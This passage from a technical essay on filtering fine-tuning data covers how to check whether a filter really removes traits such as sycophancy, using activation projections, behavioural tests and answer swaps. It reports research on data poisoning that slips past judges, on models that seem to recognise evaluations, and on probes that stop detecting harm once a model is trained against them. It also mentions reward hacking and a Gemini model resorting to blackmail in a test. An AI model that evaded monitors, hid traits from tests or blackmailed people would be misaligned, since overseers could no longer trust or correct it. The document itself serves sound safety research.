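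A filter that misses some of the bad examples leaves a mixture much like these. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed how often the models were misaligned when they answered in the coding format. Judged by the standard questions, such a filter would seem to have worked completely. Dubiński and colleagues didn't measure projections, but a projection averaged over those questions might well have missed the problem too.

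Developers should therefore repeat both measurements on prompts that resemble the flagged examples. They can use the flagged examples' own prompts, because the filtered model never trained on them. They can also give ordinary questions the same format, topic or system prompt as those examples. Neither kind of prompt will reveal a trigger that appears nowhere in the flagged examples, so a good result applies only to the contexts that the developers tried.

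### Only the projection falls

If the projection falls but the model still shows the trait as much as before, developers should first check that the model fine-tuned on the full data shows enough of the trait for a reduction to be visible. If it does, the trait may be affecting behaviour through something other than this direction, or the projection may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the trait.

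An experiment on steering shows how a behaviour can return while the direction once responsible for it stays suppressed. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five open models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. They presented an earlier version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*. For each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they removed some or all of what it writes along the refusal direction d:

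W′ = W − a d dᵀW

With a = 1, the matrix's output has no component along d. The edit cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset, in which about 0.1% of the responses were refusals, then raised the rate to 61%. Averaged over the five models, fine-tuning reversed 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour.

To find out whether training had simply undone the edit, Glass and colleagues calculated how much of the weights' original strength along d had returned:

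recovery = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A recovery of 1 would mean that all of it had returned. Recovery averaged 0.01 in these runs, and no run in the study exceeded 0.02. The models had apparently come to refuse by some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Anyone who checked only the weights along d would have concluded that the models still did not refuse.

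A low projection on v after filtering could mislead in the same way if the remaining data teaches the trait by another mechanism. The comparison is loose, because Glass and colleagues measured weights, not activations, and editing a direction out of the weights is much more drastic than removing examples. How much of the behaviour returned also depended on the training. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the refusal rate was only 7%. Glass and colleagues suggest that behaviour returns to the extent that the new training rewards it.

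To check whether the trait now follows a different direction, developers can extract a new one from the filtered model's own answers, with and without the trait. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe three ways in which a concept can become separated from the direction that used to detect it:

- The concept moves to another direction. A newly extracted direction will find it.
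- The layer loses the information. No method will find it at that layer.
- The concept takes a nonlinear form. Suppose that responses with the trait lie at +1 or −1 along some axis, equally often, and the rest lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so the difference of means finds nothing. But the squares of the positions average 1 and 0, so a method that uses squares can separate the groups.

Fel and colleagues observed these changes in models they had trained to lower the reading itself. Filtering doesn't do that, so a route that never involved v seems a more likely explanation than a nonlinear code.

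The other possibility is that v partly measures something unrelated to the trait. For example, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of a small Qwen model, each on a different trait, and measured how far the average activation on 50 neutral prompts had shifted. Some of the traits had opposite effects on behaviour, yet every pair of shifts had a positive cosine similarity. One axis, common to all the models, made up 52% of the length of each shift. They call this common movement drift.

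A filter can lower the projection by reducing drift, without changing the trait. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), where the first dimension is drift and the second is the trait. The random-removal run shifts the model by (1, 0.5), which raises its projection by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The filter happens to remove examples that cause a lot of drift, so the filtered run shifts the model by only (0.5, 0.5), which raises its projection by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The rise is 30% smaller, although the trait is equally strong in both runs.

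Developers can correct for drift with a benign run, in which they fine-tune the same model on data that targets no trait. If this also raises the projection on v, then v partly measures drift. When all the runs drift equally, it is enough to subtract the benign run's rise from the others. In the example they do not, so the developers need to remove the drift axis from v. If g is the benign run's shift, scaled to length 1, they measure the projection on

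v′ = v − (v · g) g

and rescale v′ to length 1. In the example, g = (1, 0) and v′ = (0, 1), so both runs score 0.5 and the apparent improvement disappears.

This correction can remove too much, because drift may include part of the trait. Hunter and colleagues trained three later models on "nothing in particular" and measured their behaviour, but not their activations. In one, traits shifted about half as much as they typically did after training on an unrelated trait, and the model became slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Developers should therefore report the projection both with and without the correction.

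### Only the behaviour falls

This outcome may mean that the filter worked and the disagreement comes from a flaw in v. It may also mean that the trait is still in the model and the test failed to bring it out. Developers may be tempted to assume the first explanation because they care about behaviour.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, found such a case in chains of models. They trained a small Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, had that copy write new ones, and repeated this for ten generations. They ran three separate chains and discarded every sequence that contained a word.

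The behavioural measure was the number of answers that mentioned an owl when the model was given 20 prompts asking it to choose an animal. The direction was calculated from the difference in activations between the first, owl-trained models and the original model. For each chain, this calculation used only the first models of the other two chains, so that the direction did not depend on the chain it measured.

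Between the first and tenth generations after the owl-trained model, the share of owl answers fell from 56% to 21%. The projection fell only from about 75% to 58% of the owl-trained model's value. It had nearly levelled off, though Vo and colleagues found it was still declining slowly.

These numbers alone are weak evidence of a disagreement, because a share of answers and a distance along a direction have different scales. The share of owl answers depends on how strongly the model favours owls relative to every other animal, so a small drop in its internal preference for owls could cause a large drop in that share.

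A second result is more convincing. All the models were trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty one, the tenth-generation models mentioned no owls in 180 answers, but their projections stayed positive on all 20 prompts, at 26–29% of the owl-trained models' values. The projection was essentially zero in a control chain that began without an owl preference.

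Vo and colleagues then steered the original model strongly along the shifts of the tenth-generation models. With the empty system prompt, 18.9% of its answers mentioned an owl, while the same steering with a control model's shift produced no owl mentions. The later models therefore still contained something that could produce the preference, although they did not show it with that prompt.

Developers who filter data can build a similar direction by subtracting the untrained model's activations from those of the full-data run. A positive projection is not enough without a control, because Vo and colleagues also got positive projections from a meaningless direction built from two sets of prompts about dolphins. The behavioural test should also include several system prompts, especially any that appear in the training data.

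Drift can make a real fall in projection look negligible. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the projection by 1.0 in the random-removal run, 0.9 in the filtered run and 0.85 in a benign run. The filter seems to have prevented only 10% of the rise. If drift accounts for 0.85 in every run, the remaining rise is 0.15 in the random-removal run and 0.05 in the filtered run, a reduction of two-thirds.

The projection can also stay high because a model represents a trait without acting on it. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it. In the same way, a model might represent that a user wants flattery and still give an honest answer. Running the filtered model's answers through the original model, as suggested earlier, can test this. A low projection in the original model means that the text itself has become less sycophantic.

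A more worrying explanation is that the model recognizes the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in six open models. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Given a real conversation and a benchmark question, the direction at each model's best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time in all six models.

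The models' answers hardly ever revealed this. In at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 benchmark prompts, an LLM judge found no sign that the model had recognized a test. The projection also failed to predict which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Yet Heidari and colleagues could make the models they steered mention tests more often by pushing activations towards the evaluation side.

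Behaviour is therefore also an imperfect standard, since activations can reveal something that the answers do not. However, Heidari and colleagues did not show that the models behaved better because they recognized a test. The direction may partly detect the differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and real conversations.

If models recognize that they are being tested, this is more likely to hide a trait in every training run being compared than to make a filter look good. All the models get the same prompts, so the filter would look falsely effective only if the filtered model recognized the tests more often than the random-removal model, or reacted to them more strongly. Developers can check for this by comparing the two models' projections on an evaluation direction and by repeating the behavioural test with prompts from real conversations. If the filtered model's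 advantage disappears on realistic prompts, the original result was probably misleading.

### Neither falls

When neither measure falls, the filter has probably failed. If the mean score of the kept data has not fallen, there is a mistake in the code. If that score has fallen, the full-data, flagged-only and true-label runs can show whether the data, the ranking or the cutoff caused the failure. Developers should also check that both measures clearly distinguish the untrained model from one that certainly has the trait, such as a model instructed to be sycophantic. Otherwise the filter may have worked without either measure detecting it.

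Sometimes filtering is the wrong method, as with the neutral-looking OLMo 3 pairs that taught sycophancy. Fel and colleagues reduced this kind of sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the data. They added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × mean of (influence of v)²

Here, the influence of v is how much the sycophancy direction affects the model's preference for the accepted response over the rejected one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still represent sycophancy, but training penalizes it for preferring a response on that basis. Methods that changed only the data or the loss had failed. But because v is now part of what training optimizes, it is a less trustworthy measure of the result.

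### Adjusting the filter over several rounds

A milder version of this problem arises when a team tries different cutoffs and scoring methods, retrains the model each time, and keeps the filter that gives the lowest projection on v. This favours filters that reduce the trait, but also filters that reduce whatever else v measures.

The simple model of an imperfect direction from earlier gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let v have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction that the trait really follows. Assume that the filters' effects on the trait and on the error in v are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The table shows how much better than the average filter the chosen one will be, in standard deviations:

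| Filters tried | Advantage in projection | Advantage in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.23 |

Choosing filters by projection still helps on average in this case, but the projection exaggerates the benefit, and by more with every round. Choosing this way can do harm if the filters that lower the projection most tend to leave more of the trait's other causes in the data. If the team changes the trait direction v between rounds, the projections from different rounds are not comparable.

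Training directly against a probe puts much more pressure on the measure, because the loss includes the probe's score and every step adjusts the weights to lower that score. A probe is a classifier that detects a trait from activations, and a trait direction is the simplest kind. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports results of this training on a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the answers stayed harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, the answers became much less harmful, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmful content.

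A fixed direction can work if the model cannot lower the score just by changing its own activations. Fel and colleagues ran the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and scored that copy's activations, so only different text could lower the score. This reduced harmfulness more than continuously updated probes did, at the same level of usefulness. But when they trained a model against reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) and let gradients flow through the probe's score, the hacking stopped and the original probe became much less reliable.

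*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested a method that is closer to filtering. Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses to each prompt from a small Gemma model and used a probe to pick the least toxic as the accepted response and the most toxic as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs lowered the share of toxic responses from 23% to 14%. Afterwards, a probe not used in the training ranked a toxic response above a harmless one about 94% of the time. When they used a text classifier to pick the pairs instead, toxicity fell to 11%, but the same kind of probe ranked the toxic response higher only 87% of the time.

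Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score to the loss as a penalty during supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments. This was less successful. With the penalty, 35% of responses were toxic, compared with 38% without it, and the probe used in training became slightly less accurate. They ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Filtering is like choosing preference pairs in that v affects which examples the model trains on, but no gradient passes through it. A few rounds of adjusting the filter also apply far less optimisation pressure than thousands of training steps. The filtered model is therefore unlikely to evade v as a model trained against a fixed probe can. But the selection effect in the table arises even if v measures exactly what it did before, because the team picked the filter that scored best on v.

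Choosing a filter by its score on a behavioural test also inflates that score, just as reporting only the best cutoff does. Developers should therefore hold back one behavioural test until they have chosen the final filter, and report how many filters they tried.

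## Testing whether the trait appears without the flagged examples

A model can learn a trait from data in which no single example appears to show it. Each of the OLMo 3 preference pairs that taught sycophancy looked neutral, and training on number sequences from a misaligned model can make another model misaligned. A model may therefore still learn the trait from the kept data after filtering, even if the flagged examples show it clearly.

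Reading the kept data does not reliably rule this out. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. On 64 of them, machine-learning researchers predicted a behaviour that the data caused with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86%. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so typical data should be easier to judge. But they also cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had made the model more dishonest.

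Developers can get better evidence by training more models. They can train on a subset of data unrelated to the trait, add the flagged examples to that subset, or keep the flagged prompts and replace their answers.

### Filtering ordinary fine-tuning data

The risky-finance test checked the researchers' ranking methods, and their main experiment applied the same methods to ordinary fine-tuning data. The experiment started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on maths, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. To keep costs down, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a 1% sample of the model's fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples.

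They chose seven behaviours that seemed to arise in fine-tuning. These included refusing requests, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, and using bold text. For each behaviour they wrote 100 test questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

They then ranked all the examples for each behaviour with an LLM judge, a probe, the activation method and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10%, or in a second round the top 25%, and retrained from the same starting model. According to Epifano's summary, this did no better than removing random documents for six of the seven behaviours, the exception being refusal. For both-sides answers, the researchers also removed increasing amounts of data in the judge's order. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they removed data at random.

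The probe is similar to the vector filter and had worked well in the finance test, so the difference probably comes from how the model learns these behaviours.

Two further runs support this, one using only coding problems and the other only reasoning and science problems. Both models showed many of the same behaviours, although such data should contain few distressed users or political questions. Refusal was again different. When the researchers supplemented the coding data with the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned and rose above its level in the model trained without the top 10%. Refusal therefore seems to depend on examples that a filter can find.

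In another test, the researchers deleted only the bold markers from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This is their most surprising result and their least secure. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing bold from the right data reduced bold in the model's answers, and believed the researchers had changed only the coding data. The reader also found bold in 69% of the starting model's answers, not 29%, which would leave much less room for fine-tuning to increase it. The reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors too.

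The main experiment has other limits. It appeared as a forum post, and its small adapter run reproduced only part of the effect of full fine-tuning. On the behaviour tests, 14.5% of answers scored above zero before fine-tuning, 49% after the adapter run, and 98% in the published OLMo 3 model. A filter might do better or worse on the full dataset.

### Explanations for a trait that survives filtering

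Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same problem with its Gemini models and listed seven possible reasons filtering fails. Four of these reasons have different consequences for a projection filter.

The kept data may contain many mild examples of the trait, each too weak to flag. A slightly flattering answer has a slightly raised projection, so lowering the cutoff would catch more of these examples, but it would also remove more of the dataset.

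The model may also pick up the trait through subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's text even though the text is unrelated to the trait. Removing the examples with the highest projections would then work little better than removing random ones.

A third possibility is persona selection. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters. Fine-tuning may teach it which of these characters would have written the data, and it then takes on that character's other traits. Training on coding answers written in a typical chatbot's style could be enough to bring out a typical chatbot's flattery. Removing the flattering examples has little effect if the remaining ones still suggest the same character.

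Finally, the trait may come from earlier training. The model would then show it after any fine-tuning that teaches it to hold a conversation, and no filter on the fine-tuning data could prevent that.

| Explanation | Projection of the kept data | After training on an unrelated slice | After replacing every answer with another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Slightly raised | Little or no trait | Trait disappears |
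| Subliminal learning | Normal | Trait appears | Trait disappears |
| Persona selection | Normal or slightly raised | Trait appears | Trait disappears if the new answers suggest a different character |
| Earlier training | Normal | Trait appears | Trait remains |

The table assumes that the same model wrote the answers inside and outside the slice, and that a model without the trait wrote the replacements.

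There is some evidence that filtering failed for OLMo 3 because the model had already learned the behaviours in earlier training. The researchers cut off the published model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It showed most of the behaviours without any fine-tuning. Only refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new after fine-tuning. But filtering had also failed for validating feelings, so earlier training cannot be the whole explanation.

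Filtering out the overt examples can also fail when they were never the main source of the trait. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested a form of distillation in which a student model writes answers and a misaligned teacher guides how it updates on them. Before each update, a judge removed the student's incoherent or misaligned answers, leaving 80–85% of all answers. After training, the Llama student was misaligned 39.6% of the time with this filter and 39.3% without it. The results for Qwen and OLMo were just as close. The teacher still influenced how the student updated on the remaining answers.

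### Subliminal learning and projection filters

In the number-sequence experiments described earlier, one model (the teacher) wrote the text and another (the student) picked up the teacher's preference from it. This data is a hard test for a projection filter because the text has no visible sign of the trait.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether a teacher's preference can be detected in activations before training. They gave teachers a favourite animal with a system prompt or by steering. They then ran the original model on 512 number lists from a steered teacher and 512 lists that the original model had written without any preference. The difference between the average activations did not correlate with the direction for the animal.

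This comparison is almost the same as an average projection difference, because the control lists are what the untrained model would write. A projection filter would therefore have had no useful signal on average. Yet students trained on the other kind of list did acquire the preference.

In Gemma 2B, however, the average gradient of the loss on the steered teacher's lists did correlate with the animal's direction. The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. For teachers with a system prompt, neither activations nor gradients revealed anything. The derivation of the projection difference assumed that gradients align with activation differences, and here they do not. Methods that compute gradients, such as Concept Influence, might detect some of these examples. However, Hadley and Gultepe point out that they already knew which animal to look for, and developers usually would not.

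The trained student can still move along the trait direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how a system prompt about an animal shifts a model's activations. They then trained a student on the prompted model's number lists, without the system prompt, and the student's activations shifted in much the same direction. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the student's preference for the animal. The kept data can therefore have a normal projection while the retrained model's projection rises along with the trait. Measuring the retrained model's projection can then reveal a failure that the data scores missed.

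But a low projection would not rule out subliminal learning. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without moving clearly along the animal's direction. Hadley and Gultepe computed that direction from questions about the animal, while Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the system prompt that created the preference. This difference may explain the conflicting results. If so, whether developers see a rise in projection depends on how they extracted the direction.

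### Where subliminal learning may not apply

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model. Other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, according to Google DeepMind. The original form of subliminal learning therefore probably does not explain the OLMo 3 results.

Whether the trait appears also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA adapters of different ranks (the rank sets how many independent directions of change an adapter can make to each weight matrix). The preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. Developers who test a filter with a small adapter and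 then fine-tune the full model may therefore see a trait in the test that the final model would not learn. Repeating the most important comparison with the final model's training method would check for this.

The system prompt can also hide the effect, as it did in the chains of owl-preferring models. Nief and colleagues trained a model with Qwen's default system prompt and a rank-32 adapter. When they tested it with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% baseline.

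Some forms of hidden transfer do not require the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to share a starting model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies deliberate data poisoning, where someone plants an unwanted preference in a dataset. Models from one company acquired a preference from text written by another company's model. When GPT-4.1 was trained on data that favoured Catholicism, with a random 10% of the examples removed, it named Catholicism as its favourite religion 64% of the time. Filtering with an LLM judge that knew the target and how the data was made did no better (66%). Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the rate only to 44%.

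Draganov and colleagues also tried four filters that detect examples with unusual vector representations, and the preference still appeared with each of them. These filters used a separate small model instead of the student's activations, and they did not target a particular trait. The result suggests that projection filters could also fail, but it does not test them directly. The experiment was also extreme, since every example in the main datasets came from a model with the planted preference. In ordinary data, such examples would usually be a minority.

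Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn associations between subtle wording and particular subjects in pretraining, and that different models share these associations. The researchers have not identified the wording responsible. If they are right, phantom transfer is closer to the mild-examples explanation than to subliminal learning, but each example is too mild for even an informed judge to recognize.

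The transferred trait may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's data can raise a related trait in the student, sometimes more than it raises the teacher's own trait. A behavioural test that measures only the filtered trait would miss this.

### Swapping answers in Gemini's training data

Google DeepMind tested the explanations by changing the answers in a training set while keeping the prompts the same. The team studied supervised fine-tuning because it had found in an earlier update that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had similar results to production versions on most safety tests. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

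The new study tracked three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. It sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. The model showed both date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither to a comparable degree when trained on the answers from the OLMo data. Every run used the same prompts and starting model, so the answers must have made the difference, and earlier training alone can't explain the two traits. Runs with answers from two other companies' models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, led to the same conclusion.

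By contrast, negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts to OLMo's, but hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. Replacing the answers to flagged prompts would probably not prevent a trait like this.

To find the answers responsible, the team then sorted the prompts by features of their answers and changed one subset at a time. For date confusion, the most important subset was the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it was the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play.

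| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo data | Appears |
| OLMo data | Gemini | Does not appear |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

The last two rows matter most for filtering. Replacing the answers to 5–7% of the prompts prevented the trait, but deleting the same prompts did not. A developer who identified exactly the right prompts and deleted them would therefore have wrongly concluded that those prompts had nothing to do with the trait.

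The team suggests that similar behaviour in the remaining answers can still teach the trait after the selected examples are removed. For instance, Gemini's general willingness to play roles may lead to blackmail, and many of its answers could teach that willingness. The result does not settle whether mild examples or persona selection is responsible. A single Gemini-like character is unlikely to explain all three traits, because they responded differently to the same changes. The team also counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. This argument excludes only the original form of subliminal learning, because phantom transfer does not require shared starting weights.

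The evidence for blackmail is weaker than for date confusion. Nearly every subset the team changed affected blackmail, including one that contained less than 1% of the prompts. A model also has to notice an opportunity for blackmail before acting on it, and the fine-tuned OLMo model almost never noticed one. After training on OLMo answers, Gemini noticed opportunities slightly less often, but it was also less likely to use the ones it noticed. The team describes the work as an informal research update, and it chose the subsets by guessing what might matter, not by using a trait direction.

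### Why replacing an answer can achieve more than deleting it

An invented example shows how deletion can fail while replacement succeeds. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. A filter flags 100 of them, each of which pushes the model one unit towards sycophancy. The other 900 are mildly sycophantic and push it by 0.2 units each. The average push is

(100 × 1 + 900 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.28

If developers delete the flagged examples, the average push of the remaining 900 is 0.20. If they instead replace each flagged answer with one that pushes the model one unit away from sycophancy, the average is

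(100 × (−1) + 900 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.08

Deletion reduces the push by 29% and replacement by 71%. The replacement answers counteract what the mild examples teach, which deletion cannot do.

For the same reason, a successful replacement does not show that the flagged examples caused the trait. Here, those examples account for only 36% of the original push (100 of 280 units).

The source of the new answers also matters. Developers might replace a flagged answer with y′, the untrained model's own answer to the prompt. On average, this has no effect at the first training step. If p(y | x) is the probability that the untrained model gives answer y to prompt x, the average gradient over its own answers is

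Σ_y p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_y ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Replacing flagged answers with the model's own is therefore much like deleting them, at least at the start of training. Later on, these answers can pull the model back towards its original behaviour. To get a stronger effect, developers need answers that show the opposite of the trait more clearly than the untrained model does.

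Epifano's experiment with bad medical advice directly tests whether the trait appears without the flagged examples. Besides deleting examples, as described earlier, Epifano had another model rewrite the same bad examples as correct answers to the same questions.

| Share of bad examples changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
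| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

At 25%, correction lowered misalignment by 9.0 points and deletion lowered it by 1.7. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant at 25% and 50%, but not at 10%. Correction also worked better than deletion in a Gemma model and on financial advice. The corrected model gave better answers to new medical questions as well.

Epifano used two more controls to find out why correction works. The first reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept the bad advice. Misalignment was 29.6%, so rewording alone showed no benefit, although three training runs were too few to rule out a small one. The second deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. Misalignment was 23.1%, between the results for deletion (26.8%) and correction (19.5%). Some of the benefit of correction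 therefore seems to come from adding good medical advice of any kind, and some from correcting the bad answers themselves. The latter is less certain because the difference between the second control and correction was not significant when Epifano repeated the comparison.

Epifano found that correcting the quarter of the bad answers that an LLM judge picked as most harmful left misalignment 3.5 points lower than correcting a random quarter. A good ranking can therefore be useful even if deleting the top-ranked examples achieves little.

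### Running the tests

The test with an unrelated slice should come first because it needs no new answers. Developers who filter for sycophancy could train one model on coding problems alone, after checking that no user in them asks for praise or states a false belief, and a second model on a random sample of the full dataset with the same number of examples. If the coding model is about as sycophantic as the second model, the flagged examples are not necessary for the trait. If it is much less sycophantic, the trait probably depends on something outside the slice.

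For an add-back test, developers add the flagged examples to the slice and train again. A control run adds an equal number of random examples from the kept data. Unlike a flagged-only run, this shows whether the flagged examples produce the trait when the model also learns from ordinary data. The table gives two invented sets of results for a model that was sycophantic 3% of the time before fine-tuning:

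| Training data | Sycophancy in case A | Sycophancy in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 coding examples | 4% | 17% |
| Coding examples and 2,000 flagged examples | 16% | 19% |
| Coding examples and 2,000 random kept examples | 5% | 18% |

In case A, training on the flagged examples produces sycophancy and training on an equal number of kept examples does not, so the filter has found an important source of the trait. In case B, training on the coding examples alone produces nearly all of the sycophancy. Removing the flagged examples from the full dataset is therefore unlikely to reduce it much, even if every one of them is obviously sycophantic.

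Even in Case A, the filter may still fail on the full dataset, because the kept data may be much larger than the 2,000 examples in the control, and many mild examples could together produce the trait. Developers still have to train on all the kept data and compare the result with a random-removal run.

In case B, they need to find out why coding examples produce sycophancy. They can have a non-sycophantic model from another developer answer the same coding problems, then fine-tune on those answers instead. If the sycophancy disappears, something in the original answers was responsible, as in subliminal learning or persona selection. If it remains, earlier training is the more likely cause. They can also cut off a sycophantic answer just before the flattery and have the model from before fine-tuning continue it. If it often continues with flattery, the trait was probably there before fine-tuning.

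The swap test keeps the flagged prompts but replaces their answers with ones that lack the trait. Developers should compare it with deleting the same prompts and with replacing the answers to an equal number of random prompts. The random control is needed because changing any answers can weaken a trait, as in Xiao and Aranguri's label swap. A third comparison rewords the flagged answers but keeps the sycophancy, to check whether rewording alone has an effect.

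Developers should also run the swap in reverse, by having another model answer all the prompts and then restoring the original answers to the flagged ones. If the trait returns, those answers are enough to produce it. Google DeepMind's study got this result for dates and role-play. That result is better evidence about the cause than showing only that replacing the flagged answers removes the trait.

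If the developers choose replacement answers because they have a low projection on v, a low projection in the retrained model again results partly from that choice. If a different model writes the replacements, the retrained model could also learn that model's unwanted traits, so the behavioural test should cover more than sycophancy.

### Where filtering works

Despite these failures, filtering can work. It works best when a recognizable part of the dataset causes the trait and the rest does not. This was true of the half-bad datasets of Kowal and colleagues and the risky-finance mixture, and refusal in OLMo 3 seems to have been similar. In such cases, adding back the flagged examples should restore the trait, while adding an unrelated slice of the data should not.

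*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted traits such as formality, cheerfulness and overconfidence in a model's training data and compared several ways of suppressing them. For broad, diffuse traits, removing the tokens that carried the trait was less reliable than keeping them and changing how the model learned from them. An answer can be formal in every sentence, so there may be no small part to remove.

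Filtering ordinary data can still help somewhat. Chen and colleagues, whose *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark measured misbehaviour after fine-tuning, also filtered UltraChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They forecast which kinds of misbehaviour the data would cause, then removed the examples responsible. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.13 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data, by 0.09 on the filtered data, and by 0.21 on a random half of the data. The filter's advantage grew when they added sycophantic examples to a tenth of the data. This fits the pattern in the other studies, since the added examples gave the filter a clearer target.

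If an unrelated slice of the data already produces the trait, changing how the model trains may work better than a stricter filter. Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's early in training and then fades. In their experiments with maths solutions, the penalty reduced the average rise in the favoured animal's probability from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The models' maths scores still improved by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Paraphrasing the data worked less consistently, and the preference often remained.

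## Sizing the test and wording the claim

In the risky-finance test, 13.94% of the model's answers were misaligned after random removal and 2.65% after filtering with the probe. The researchers asked only eight questions and sampled 100 answers to each. How confidently we can rule out luck as the cause of this large gap depends on whether those answers amount to 800 measurements or to something much closer to eight.

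### Counting answers to the same question

A measured rate usually differs somewhat from the rate that an unlimited test would give. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a rate p measured on N independent answers, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

With N = 800, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for the rate of 13.94% and 0.6 points for the rate of 2.65%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.35 points. The observed difference of 11.29 points is therefore 8.4 standard errors. Since about two are enough for statistical significance at the 5% level, chance seems a very unlikely explanation.

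This calculation is wrong if some questions bring out the trait much more than others. Paulo and colleagues found large differences between their 44 questions, with the highest rates mostly on questions about safety and harm. If the eight finance-test questions happen to bring out the trait unusually often, sampling more answers to them will not reveal it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Multiple answers to the same question then form a cluster, and treating them as independent gives the wrong standard error. The same problem arises when several questions share a passage of text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error.

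When every question has K answers, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of r, clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × r

If r = 0.2 in the finance test, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the 800 answers give as much information as 800 / 20.8 ≈ 38 independent ones. The standard error of the 13.94% rate then rises to 5.6 percentage points, and the difference between the two models is only 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant.

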